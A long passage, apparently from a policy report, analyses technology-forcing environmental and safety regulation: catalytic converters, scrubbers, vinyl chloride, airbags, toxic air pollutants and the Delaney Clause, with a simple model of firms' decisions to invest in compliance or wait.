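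Even so, the timing of the patents is hard to explain without the law. Patenting rose when Congress set demanding limits and fell as it postponed them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the industry had developed three-way catalysts by the mid-1970s but doubted it could perfect them by the original deadline. If so, the 1970 limits had prompted much of the invention before Congress relaxed them in 1977.

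Much of that invention came from outside the car companies. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010), in *Forcing technological change*, used patents, expert interviews, engineers' conference papers and learning curves, and found that component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took the lead. Suppliers such as Engelhard, a catalyst maker, and Corning, a glass and ceramics firm, had good reason to invest because the law had created a market for their products. EPA could also get technical information from these suppliers, whose interests differed from those of the carmakers.

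### Scrubbers

Power-plant scrubbers are a comparable case from another industry. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005), Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell used patents, laboratory spending, conference records, cost trends and interviews to trace how sulphur dioxide controls developed. They concluded that regulation, and even the expectation of it, did more to stimulate invention than government research money. The number of American firms selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

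Unlike a workable car catalyst, the scrubber was an old device. A London power station had used one in 1926, but most plants relied on tall chimneys or cleaner coal into the 1960s. American law created enough demand for firms to build scrubbers at scale. Much of the improvement came after the first plants had complied, as operators learned to run scrubbers more cheaply and reliably.

Taylor and colleagues attribute the demand for scrubbers in the 1970s partly to the technology-based limits on new plants and partly to the tight deadline for meeting the health-based air standard. This fits the earlier evidence that the two kinds of standard worked together, but it makes their effects hard to separate. Strictness also influenced which design won. Wet scrubbers cost considerably more than dry ones but came to dominate, partly because they can remove over 95% of the sulphur dioxide, while the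 leading dry system removes 80–90%.

### Vinyl chloride and forecasts of cost

The workplace limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, is a well-known case of a limit that manufacturers said they could not meet. In early 1974 an American manufacturer reported that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer. Later that year OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1, averaged over a working day. One industry forecast was that the new limit would cost the economy $65 billion or more.

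A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1975. The statute limits OSHA to feasible standards, and the court read it as letting OSHA require improvements that firms had yet to develop. OSHA had also allowed workers to wear respirators where engineering controls could not yet reduce exposure enough, so plants could stay open while their engineers worked on the problem. Manufacturers sealed their equipment and found better ways to strip leftover gas from the plastic, and most plants complied within a few years. By the figures usually quoted, OSHA forecast a cost of about $1 billion and firms spent roughly a quarter of that.

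Cost forecasts can be too high because forecasters price the equipment that exists, and firms then look for something cheaper. Companies that oppose a rule also have a motive to choose high estimates. But vinyl chloride is famous because the error was so large, and one case cannot show how often forecasts are too high.

The cost figures for cars are harder to interpret. In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences expected the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst. EPA later estimated that a 90% cut from the levels before 1970 cost about $746 per car. This doesn't show that the engineers of 1973 were too optimistic, because the later figure covers more equipment, including the electronics of the 1980s, and comes after years of inflation. The forecasts of an industrial shutdown were certainly wrong, although Congress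 and EPA relaxed the limits several times before anyone could test them in full.

### What carmakers would have invented anyway

Carmakers did little about emissions before governments intervened. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted a device to cars sold in California that returned leaking engine gases to the cylinders, but Lee and colleagues report that they did not actively pursue other controls. They had little market incentive to do so, because the buyer of a cleaner car pays its whole cost but gets almost none of the benefit of the cleaner air. Early controls also made cars harder to start in the cold and slower to accelerate, and the National Academy of Sciences thought they might increase fuel consumption by up to 12%.

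Johnson concludes that the companies would probably not have addressed air pollution without regulation. She also finds that the work later gained its own momentum, as engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used computers to control combustion more precisely. Some of that would surely have happened without regulation, since cheap microprocessors and expensive petrol gave carmakers other reasons to install electronic fuel control. They had no such reasons to install catalysts, which do nothing for the driver.

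Without the 1970 Act, California would still have regulated car emissions, as it had since the 1960s, and the state was large enough to matter to every manufacturer. It might have forced some version of the converter by itself, though probably later and with less unleaded petrol in the rest of the country. The national law therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the cars of 1970 and 1981, and nobody can say how large a part.

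Gerard and Lave's comparison with airbags suggests that the converter, too, might have come much later under a less determined regulator. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that the comparison treats both devices as ready once manufacturers had introduced them. A system can reach the market and still need years of joint work by carmakers and suppliers, so some of the difference between converters and airbags may be technical.

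The deadline may also have influenced which technology firms developed. Leventhal noted that Congress had hoped to make the industry study new types of engine, yet most of the work went into devices that cleaned the exhaust of existing engines. That was natural for firms with billions of dollars invested in piston engines and only a few years to comply. In 1973 Ruckelshaus found that rotary, stratified-charge and diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits, but that manufacturers could not switch to them in time to supply more than a fraction of the market. With a later deadline, manufacturers might have developed a different engine, or they might only have introduced the converter later.

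### Zero-emission cars

In 1990 California required large manufacturers to make 2% of the cars they offered for sale there zero-emission by 1998, rising to 10% in 2003, which in practice meant battery cars. Lee and colleagues class zero-emission cars, like the converter, as a radical change that undermines carmakers' existing expertise, because these cars need a fundamentally different drivetrain. Batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later revised the rest several times. The early mandate produced a few thousand electric cars and a good deal of research, but much of the later progress in batteries came from makers of portable electronics and from subsidies in other countries.

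In 2022 California adopted a rule under which all new cars sold in 2035 must be zero-emission or, within limits, plug-in hybrids. The state cannot enforce such a rule unless EPA waives the federal ban on separate state standards. Ruckelshaus used this waiver power in 1973 to introduce catalysts in California first. EPA granted the waiver for the 2022 rule in December 2024, but Congress voted to cancel it, and President Trump signed the resolution in June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the procedure Congress used is meant for federal rules and that a waiver is not one.

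The European Union adopted its own version in 2023, requiring a 100% cut in carbon dioxide from the exhausts of new cars by 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering this to 90%. Carmakers would have to offset the rest with cleaner fuels or low-carbon steel made in the Union. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree before the change became law.

When California and the European Union set these targets, manufacturers were already selling battery cars in large numbers. The dispute over 2035 is therefore more about price, the supply of chargers and whether drivers will buy the cars than about whether anyone can build a compliant one.

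## Why firms invest in compliance or wait for the rule to give way

In the early 1970s American carmakers spent heavily on emission controls while asking EPA and Congress for more time. Both responses can make sense when nobody yet knows how to meet a standard. A simple model shows when research is worth its cost to a firm and why a heavier sanction can lead the firm to do less research.

### A model of the decision

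A firm can spend R on research that succeeds with probability p. If the research succeeds, complying costs a further c. A firm that does not comply by the deadline faces a sanction with probability q, which represents enforcement credibility. The sanction costs the firm L, such as a fine or the profit lost when the government bars a product from sale.

If the firm does no research, it expects to lose qL. If it does the research, it pays R whatever happens, and then either succeeds and pays c or fails and faces the same expected loss of qL. Its expected cost is:

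R + pc + (1 − p)qL

The firm invests only if this is less than qL, which simplifies to R < p(qL − c). Put another way, the expected loss from waiting has to exceed the cost of complying plus the cost of the research, scaled up for the chance of failure:

qL > c + R/p

Suppose that c is $2 billion, R is $1 billion and p is 0.5. The firm then does the research only if the expected loss exceeds $4 billion. If the sanction is $5 billion and the firm thinks it 90% likely, the expected loss is $4.5 billion and the firm does the research. If the sanction is $10 billion but the firm thinks it only 30% likely, the expected loss is $3 billion and the firm waits.

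Adding a rival with a 30% chance of meeting the standard makes enforcement more credible. Once one firm has complied, the others will struggle to claim that compliance is impossible, so we assume that the rival's success makes enforcement certain. If the rival fails, credibility (q) stays at 0.3. Combining the two cases raises q to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.51, which is high enough for the $10 billion sanction to work.

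| Sanction, L ($ billion) | Credibility, q | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.25 | Research |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Wait |
| 10, with a rival | 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.55 | Research |

The model assumes that the firm cares only about its average cost, that its research either works by the deadline or fails completely, and that it earns nothing from the invention except relief from the sanction. It also assumes that the firm's research does not affect q and that the rival's chances are independent of the firm's.

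The answer is very sensitive to p, the chance that research succeeds. If p is only 10%, the expected loss must exceed $12 billion before a firm will invest, so even a certain sanction of $10 billion would not be enough. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* (Hart, 2018), a literature review for policymakers, lists twelve conditions that favour invention, one of which is that firms can see a promising technical route. As a counterexample, Hart cites California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars, which he says led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development.

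A long lead time can encourage a firm to wait even when the rule is fairly credible. Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, mention a "rational incentive to delay irreversible investments" in explaining why American fuel-economy rules did more than higher petrol prices. In the example with a $5 billion sanction, suppose the firm could postpone its research until it knew whether the government would enforce the rule, and still finish in time. It would avoid the whole research cost in the one case in ten where the rule collapsed, reducing its expected cost from $4.25 billion to $4.05 billion. A short lead time prevents such waiting but favours add-on devices over new designs, as it did with car engines.

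A firm's choice also depends on what it expects other firms to do. Suppose two identical firms face the $10 billion sanction, and success by either makes enforcement certain for both. Each will invest if it expects the other to do research, which raises q to 0.65, and wait if it expects the other to wait, which leaves q at 0.3. Each firm's expected cost is $3 billion if both wait and $5.25 billion if both do research, so they would gain by agreeing not to do the research. The Justice Department's 1969 suit accused the carmakers of roughly this kind of agreement.

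### Regulatory hold-up

*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) analyses firms that decline to invest in order to force the government to abandon a rule. Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. If no firm has invested by the deadline, the government must either impose a very expensive rule or withdraw it. Unlike the firm in the simple model, these firms are trying to lower q.

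Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied game theory to car emissions control. According to Puller's summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), Yao found that an industry that decides jointly how much to invest will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could invent.

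Puller's own model allows for competition between firms. The regulator announces a standard, the firms do research, and the regulator then revises the standard based on the new cost of compliance. A monopolist has a reason to hold back on research, because the regulator will respond to cheaper compliance by tightening the standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In Puller's worked example, the monopolist does no research, and regulation delivers 83% of the maximum possible welfare gain. It would deliver 98% if the regulator could commit to the original standard.

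With two competing firms, regulation delivers 99% of the possible gain even if the regulator cannot commit to a standard, and 100% if it can. If one firm holds back, the other can invent, prompt the regulator to tighten the standard, and leave its competitor with higher costs. This advantage depends on the inventing firm keeping its invention to itself. In Puller's model, both firms stop doing research when 80% of each firm's technology leaks to the other.

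He also finds that the effect of unequal compliance costs depends on the size of the gap. If one firm's costs are somewhat higher, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, so the stronger firm has little reason to invent. If the weaker firm's costs are much higher, the stronger firm may invent a great deal to drive it out. For some cost gaps, firms do more research when the regulator cannot commit to the standard than when it can.

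Puller warns that his figures depend on the equations he chose, and he assumes that research spending always produces results. The regulator in his model also weighs costs against benefits at every stage. A regulator bound by an absolute standard cannot do that, so firms have to seek an exit or persuade the legislature to change the law.

Some firms have used invention to raise their rivals' costs. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, while smaller producers lagged far behind. It then supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty restricting CFCs, and planned to begin its own phase-out a year early. Some analysts thought it wanted to replace a crowded market with one it could dominate.

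The oil company Unocal developed cleaner petrol, applied for a patent in December 1990, and the following June showed California's regulators that such petrol could be made fairly cheaply. In November 1991 the state adopted a standard that overlapped with key parts of the patent, which Unocal had not disclosed. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

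A firm that invests early also risks losing its money if the government changes its mind. Blackmon and Zeckhauser's *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process* describes how a regulator can appropriate the value of a plant once a utility has built it. Judge Leventhal raised a related danger for carmakers, that the government would excuse the slower competitors of a company that had tooled up early.

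### General Motors, Ford and Chrysler

The three largest American carmakers faced the same limits and deadline under the 1970 Act, which makes them a natural test of the model. According to Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggest that Chrysler may not have done so because it doubted that regulators would enforce the Act, since Congress had left EPA with few administrative options.

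That fits the model, with Chrysler assigning a lower value to q. But Chrysler was also the smallest of the three, and size alone could produce the same decision. A smaller firm sells fewer cars, so it has less to lose from a ban and less to pay for converters, but the research may cost it just as much. If the firm facing a $5 billion sanction had half the sales, L would be $2.5 billion and c would be $1 billion, while R would stay at $1 billion. Its expected loss would have to exceed $3 billion to justify the research. At a credibility of 0.9, that loss would be only $2.25 billion, so the smaller firm would wait even though it was as sure of enforcement as the larger one.

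Chrysler could also hope to buy the technology from a supplier once others had paid to develop it. Without direct evidence of what its managers believed, the comparison only weakly supports the credibility explanation. General Motors and Ford had also applied to have the deadline suspended. A firm can lobby against a rule while doing research in case the rule survives.

### The airbag mandate

In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, required "passive" crash protection, which works without any action by the occupants. Manufacturers had to provide it in the front seats by July 1973 and in every seat a year later. The test used a dummy in frontal crashes at up to 30 miles an hour. Officials made clear that they had airbags in mind.

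Gerard and Lave's political explanation for the airbag's long delay is that NHTSA had set its own deadline and could change it, whereas only Congress could postpone the emission limits, apart from the one-year suspension. As Lee and colleagues summarize the argument, this made EPA a more credible enforcer than NHTSA and harder for carmakers to resist.

In October 1971 NHTSA also accepted an alternative to the airbag, the interlock, which stops a car from starting until its occupants have fastened their seat belts. Ford chose the interlock and put off airbags. General Motors (GM), the technical leader, fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for testing and ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton. GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then dropped the option and joined the other manufacturers in opposing the rule.

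One firm's success does not guarantee that a rule will be enforced. General Motors had working airbags on sale, yet the airbag mandate still gave way. Poor sales may even have strengthened the case against the mandate by suggesting that drivers did not want airbags.

Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began fitting them widely the next year. Lee and colleagues cite a history by John Graham that attributes this mainly to customers' growing interest in safety. A new federal rule was also phasing in automatic belts or airbags, starting with the 1987 models, so customer demand was probably not the only cause.

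Weak enforcement does not seem to have stopped invention. Lee and colleagues counted 6,357 car-safety patents from 1968 to 1998, about three times as many as for emission controls, and the two counts rose and fell at similar times. Higher compliance costs for safety equipment were associated with more safety patents the following year, and the association also held for airbags and seat belts. Firms may therefore have kept inventing while delaying the much larger expense of fitting the devices to every car. But the cost figures cover several safety rules, so they do not show the effect of the airbag mandate alone.

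The two comparisons also suggest that limiting an agency's discretion can have opposite effects. EPA had little discretion, so carmakers could not easily persuade it to postpone the deadline, but this may also have led Chrysler to doubt that EPA would enforce it. Limiting an agency's power to postpone a deadline makes a standard more credible only if the agency also has a sanction it is willing to use.

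### Designs that raise enforcement credibility

One remedy is a graded penalty, which rises with the size or number of a firm's violations. Under the 1970 Act, a car model that narrowly failed certification was barred from sale, just as a very dirty one was. Officials would find it easier to collect a fine of a few hundred dollars a car than to order the industry-wide shutdown that Leventhal thought would never happen. In the model, a $5 billion sanction that firms expect to pay gives them more reason to invest in compliance than a $10 billion one they think is unlikely to be imposed.

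The drawback of graded penalties is that a firm can choose to pay them instead of complying. With the same research and compliance costs, a fine of $3 billion would be too small to induce research, even if it were certain. The government would collect the money, but the public would not get the protection the standard was meant to provide. Governments can also weaken graded penalties. American fuel-economy law used a fine that depended on the number of cars sold, and in 2025 Congress reduced it to zero.

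Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax, charged on every ton, may not overcome hold-up by itself, but that tradable permits can. The government caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell the right to emit. In one equilibrium, every firm invests and the government keeps the rule, even if nobody trades a permit. This is probably because a firm that has not invested can buy permits instead of closing, so a single holdout has less power to force the government to retreat.

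Competing suppliers, which profit only if carmakers comply, are a second way to raise q, the rule's credibility. If three suppliers each have an independent 30% chance of success, and one success is enough to make enforcement certain, q rises from 0.3 to 0.76. Hart credits Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car industry, with introducing the catalytic converter. Suppliers that sell to every carmaker remove the advantage over rivals that Puller's firms gain by inventing, but the suppliers then do the inventing instead.

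Other firms must also be able to adopt the technology in time. Nader, in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, pointed out that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, had met the 1975 limits in EPA tests while Detroit's carmakers called them impossible. Ruckelshaus still suspended the limits, partly because the large manufacturers could not switch engines quickly enough. If a rival's success raises credibility to 0.5 instead of 1, overall q in the $10 billion example is 0.36. The expected loss is then $3.6 billion, and the firm goes back to waiting.

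Competition may matter more than the choice of legal instrument. Gratton and Lee (2026) argue in *Market Power Is Power* that firms can use irreversible technology choices to avoid future regulation, and that their power to do so matches standard measures of market power. In their model, this is true under bans, taxes and delegation to technical experts. The result is theoretical and comes from a new working paper, but it suggests that a fine or an expert agency would do less to solve this kind of hold-up in an industry with only one or two firms.

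Independent technical assessment more directly addresses the regulator's ignorance, on which Yao's result depends. A regulator that knows what an industry could achieve can reject false claims that a standard is impossible to meet. Hart recommends hiring staff with industry experience but notes that they may come to share the industry's view. Testing also matters, because firms may use their ingenuity to cheat. Volkswagen, for example, developed software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during them.

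Good assessment also lets the regulator treat a firm that tried and failed differently from one that never tried. The suspension clause of the 1970 Act did this by requiring good-faith efforts. In the earlier example of a $10 billion sanction with a credibility of 0.3, waiting costs the firm an expected $3 billion. If a firm whose honest research fails faces only a 10% chance of the sanction, research costs an expected $2.5 billion, so the firm invests. Leniency towards failure can therefore encourage research, provided officials can tell a serious programme from a token one.

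If the government cannot raise q, it can lower R by subsidising research. In the 1970s EPA helped to pay for three pilot plants that tested competing scrubbers, and Hart considers the programme vital to reducing their cost. In the model, a subsidy covering three-quarters of the research cost would cut the expected loss needed to induce the research from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. The $10 billion sanction that firms think only 30% likely would then be enough, because it carries an expected loss of $3 billion.

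## Zero-risk rules for toxic air pollutants and food additives

The carmakers of the 1970s hoped the government would relax a standard it had already issued. When a law seems to demand zero risk, the regulator may avoid issuing a standard at all, as EPA did with most toxic air pollutants for twenty years. Congress's 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer had a different problem. It came to cover more and more substances, without a new vote, as scientists got better at detecting chemicals and testing them on animals.

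### Eight pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act covered pollutants that had no national air quality standard and could kill people or cause serious, irreversible illness. According to Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to issue them, unless a hearing showed that the pollutant was not hazardous. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety".

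Except for mercury, every pollutant that EPA listed or planned to list by the mid-1980s was a carcinogen with no known safe dose. Many people therefore read section 112 as requiring zero emissions, even if plants had to close. In 1979 EPA concluded that eliminating emissions of all such pollutants would require the country to give up coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining, and the mining and smelting of nearly every mineral.

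By 1990 EPA had listed only eight pollutants: asbestos, benzene, beryllium, coke oven emissions, inorganic arsenic, mercury, radionuclides and vinyl chloride. It had issued limits for seven of them, all but coke oven emissions. (Moore reports a complaint from public interest groups that EPA had regulated only eight, which seems to count the list rather than the limits.)

Listing a pollutant started a deadline for regulating it, so EPA had a good reason not to list one if it feared having to set a zero limit. EPA officials blamed the law, saying that it had "severely constrained" them, and asked Congress for standards based on the best technology instead. But Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, attribute the trouble to a basic dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. An agency that doesn't know what the law requires may also delay, even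 if the law turns out to be fairly lenient.

### Vinyl chloride and the two-step test

That dispute reached the courts over vinyl chloride, a gas that OSHA had limited in workplaces in 1974. EPA estimated that emissions from uncontrolled plants were causing between less than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. In 1976 it ordered a 95% cut, which would leave at most about one case a year. It chose 95% because available equipment could do no better. EPA had rejected a zero limit as too costly, so it was in effect applying a technology-based standard under a law that did not mention technology.

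The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977 and an eventual goal of zero emissions. It then took no final action for more than seven years, and in January 1985 it withdrew the proposal because the costs were unreasonable and no better equipment had been proven to work. The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal, arguing that EPA had to set the limit at zero whenever it could not identify a safe level.

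Judge Bork (1987), writing for the full D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected both positions. Congress had considered and dropped a Senate bill that would have prohibited hazardous emissions unless the evidence showed them to be harmless. He did not believe that Congress would have shut down whole industries without a single member mentioning it. But he also found that EPA had substituted feasibility for health. The agency's lawyer had conceded in court that if a carcinogen was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, EPA could set the limit at 99, provided nothing lower was feasible and the cost of going further was grossly disproportionate.

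Bork required EPA to decide in two steps:

1. EPA determines what level is "safe", considering only the risk to health. Safe does not mean free of risk, and the Administrator has to judge "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".
2. EPA then decides how far below that level to go to provide an ample margin, given what scientists do not know. Here it may consider cost and feasibility.

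EPA must set the limit at zero if no higher level carries an acceptable risk. The first step is therefore an absolute standard, but it does not require zero risk. Cost can affect how much extra protection people get, but it cannot justify a level that EPA considers unsafe.

The same court had barred any consideration of cost in setting the national air quality standards. Bork reasoned that those standards were different because Congress had tied them to a list of health-related criteria, while section 112 listed no factors.

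The test still needed a number for acceptable risk, which EPA supplied in its 1989 rules for benzene. It would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, then try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, taking cost into account. Moore, who had been counsel to the Senate's environment committee, objected that EPA could now accept risks comparable to those of dying in a car crash or a household accident.

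### Technology first, remaining risk second

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself (the list now has 188) and told EPA to set limits industry by industry. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. New plants must match the best similar plant. Within eight years of issuing a limit, EPA has to review the remaining risk and tighten the limit if people still lack an ample margin of safety. Congress kept the old wording for this second stage, and the D.C. Circuit has allowed EPA to keep using its benzene numbers.

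The first stage produced far more regulation than the old law had. EPA missed the 2000 deadline but has since issued limits for more than 170 categories of industrial sources. It estimates that emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. That figure includes emissions from cars and trucks, and some of the fall would have happened anyway as fuels improved and old factories closed.

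Comparing the results with the years before 1990 makes it hard to separate the effects of two changes Congress made at once. It replaced the health test with a technology test, and it stopped EPA from avoiding regulation of a pollutant by leaving it off the list. A statutory list with the old health test might also have produced more limits, or more lawsuits like the one over vinyl chloride.

Moore's main objection is that limits based on existing equipment cannot force anyone to invent. This is mostly true of the first stage, although plants well behind the leaders still had to improve a good deal. The old section 112 had more power to force technology in principle, but EPA used it on so few pollutants that it affected few firms.

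The second stage could still push firms beyond what the leaders have achieved, but EPA has been slow to carry it out. In 2017 a federal court set deadlines for about thirty overdue reviews. A review can lead to large cuts in emissions. In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was about thirty times more potent as a carcinogen for adults than it had thought, and in 2024 it ordered sterilising plants to make cuts that it expected to reduce their emissions of the gas by about 90%.

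The 1990 law also kept the President's power to grant two-year exemptions, which no president had used before 2025. In April of that year President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals, and in July he exempted about forty sterilising plants and some chemical works.

### A ban on additives that cause cancer

The food rule is called the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, the congressman who proposed it. Judge Schroeder (1992), in *Les v. Reilly*, traces it to Delaney's anger that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Under the clause, which Congress included in the 1958 law on food additives, no additive is considered safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a nearly identical clause for colourings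 in 1960.

FDA scientists decide whether a test was appropriate and whether the tumours found in it are evidence that an additive causes cancer. But if they find that it does, FDA may not approve the additive in any amount, whatever its benefits. This zero-risk rule applies only to cancer and only to substances that legally count as additives.

*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill 1988) found that FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. Merrill, the agency's chief counsel in the 1970s, describes several ways it avoided the clause. FDA decided that industrial pollutants such as PCBs, which reach food through rivers and fish, were not additives because they served no purpose in the food. It took the same view of aflatoxins, potent carcinogens that mould produces on peanuts. That view is harder to defend for peanut butter, where the contaminated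 peanuts are an ingredient, and FDA never tried to explain why they were not an additive.

Delay was another method. In 1960 Congress let makers keep selling existing colourings for two and a half years while they tested them, and allowed FDA to extend the period. FDA's *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985) extended it again for nine colourings, 25 years later.

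The clause may have had more effect than its four uses suggest. Merrill notes that companies rarely asked FDA to approve an additive that had caused cancer in animals. Presumably they knew FDA would refuse and dropped such substances early. The clause may therefore have worked well against new additives while FDA looked for ways to spare familiar ones.

### Saccharin

Food makers had used saccharin since the early 1900s, and diabetics relied on it. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts, and FDA proposed a ban. The agency had already removed cyclamate, the main alternative, after animal tests in 1969, so a ban would have left Americans with no approved calorie-free sweetener.

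The public objected. In November 1977 Congress barred the FDA from acting against saccharin for eighteen months and required a warning label. Congress kept renewing the moratorium. Researchers later found that the tumours in rats arose through a process that does not seem to occur in people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label requirement.

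Congress avoided the ban by exempting one popular product and left the rule in place for everything else. The ban would probably have prevented no cancers, but legislators did not know that in 1977. They acted because people wanted the sweetener, and they might have done the same for a dangerous product.

### How better detection changes the rule

Delaney's supporters thought that few additives caused cancer. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute named only four direct additives, eight colourings and three classes of contaminant as suspects. Two scientific advances overturned that assumption. Toxicologists tested more chemicals and judged 60% of the roughly 200 that the Institute tested over eight years to be carcinogenic, though they had tended to pick suspicious ones. Chemists also learned to detect traces they had previously missed.

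According to Merrill, until 1955 laboratories usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. New methods improved sensitivity more than a thousandfold. FDA researchers surveyed 120 foods in 1980–82 and found 60 chemicals, including 39 at levels below 0.05 parts per million, which they would probably have missed with the methods of 1955.

Suppose a carcinogen leaks from packaging into a food that 200 million people eat, and a zero-risk rule bans the packaging whenever inspectors can measure any residue. Suppose also that eating the food every day for life at 0.05 parts per million carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and that the risk is proportional to the dose. The old method detects residue down to 0.05 parts per million, and the new one down to 0.00005.

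| Residue (parts per million) | Lifetime risk per person | Expected cancers among 200 million people, over their lifetimes | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 | 400 | Banned | Banned |
| 0.02 | 1 in 2.5 million | 80 | Allowed | Banned |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 500 million | 0.4 | Allowed | Banned |
| 0.00002 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.08 | Allowed | Allowed |

The packaging in the second and third rows is now illegal, although neither the food nor the risk has changed. The largest risk that can escape the ban has fallen from one in a million to one in a billion, although no legislator or regulator decided that it should. Banning the packaging in the second row would prevent about eighty cancers, which may well be worth doing, but banning the packaging in the third row would probably prevent none.

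A limit based on risk would not move in this way. If the law allowed a risk of one in a million, the limit in this example would stay at 0.05 parts per million however good the instruments became. But regulators would have to trust the risk estimate. Bork warned that drawing a straight line down from high doses will always show some risk at low ones "because of the rules of arithmetic", even if there is none.

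The limit for fine particles can also tighten as the evidence improves, but only after the EPA Administrator proposes and defends a new one. Under a strict reading of the Delaney Clause, a chemist's result could be enough to tighten the restriction without that step.

Congress had noticed part of the problem by 1962, when it amended the clause for drugs given to livestock. A farmer could use a carcinogenic drug if no residue showed up in the meat under an FDA-approved test. The real limit therefore depended on which test FDA chose. For DES, a growth hormone, the food industry reported that tests could detect 100 parts per billion in 1958 and one part per billion or less by 1979.

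### Two failed attempts at an exception

Cooper, who followed Merrill as FDA's chief counsel, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how the agency gradually became more confident in estimating cancer risks. In 1986 FDA used such estimates to approve two cosmetic colourings, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It put the lifetime risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange and one in nine million for the red. FDA argued that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and proposed to exempt any additive with a risk below one in a million.

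Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, accepted that these risks were trivial. A person who ate one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin every 250 days would run a risk of one in a million, nine times that of the riskier dye. He still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance", because the rule's wording was rigid and a House committee had rejected scientists' proposal to exempt minute amounts. If the rule now produced foolish results, FDA had to ask Congress to change it.

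He also pointed out that the rule could make people less safe, because Congress had not required zero risk for harms other than cancer. A cosmetics maker that could not use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of causing cancer might switch to one with a one in 10 million risk of poisoning someone.

EPA, which sets limits for pesticides in food, tried the same exception in 1988. The law let EPA permit a carcinogenic pesticide on a raw crop if its benefits outweighed its risks, and the residue could remain in processed food if its concentration stayed within the raw-crop limit. If processing pushed the concentration above that limit, as drying grapes into raisins can, the pesticide counted as an additive and the Delaney Clause applied. The law could therefore ban one pesticide because processing concentrated it, yet allow a more dangerous one that stayed within the limit.

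EPA wanted to keep four such pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, because it considered their risks negligible. Schroeder ruled in *Les v. Reilly* that it could not. She answered the complaint about odd results much as Williams had, by saying that only Congress could revise the scheme. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

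Even then EPA moved slowly. GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in 1994 that the agency had proposed to revoke the limits for the four pesticides in processed food but had not revoked the matching limits for raw food, although its own policy called for that.

### What Congress did in 1996, and Red No. 3

The prospect of losing dozens of pesticides brought farmers, food companies and environmental groups together to negotiate. Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, whether the food is raw or processed, and must usually add an extra margin of safety for children.

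The change relaxed the law for processed food by replacing a zero-risk rule with an absolute health standard that tolerates a very small risk. It made the law stricter for raw crops, where the same standard largely replaced a weighing of costs and benefits. EPA then had ten years to review more than 9,000 existing limits and finished nearly all of them on time.

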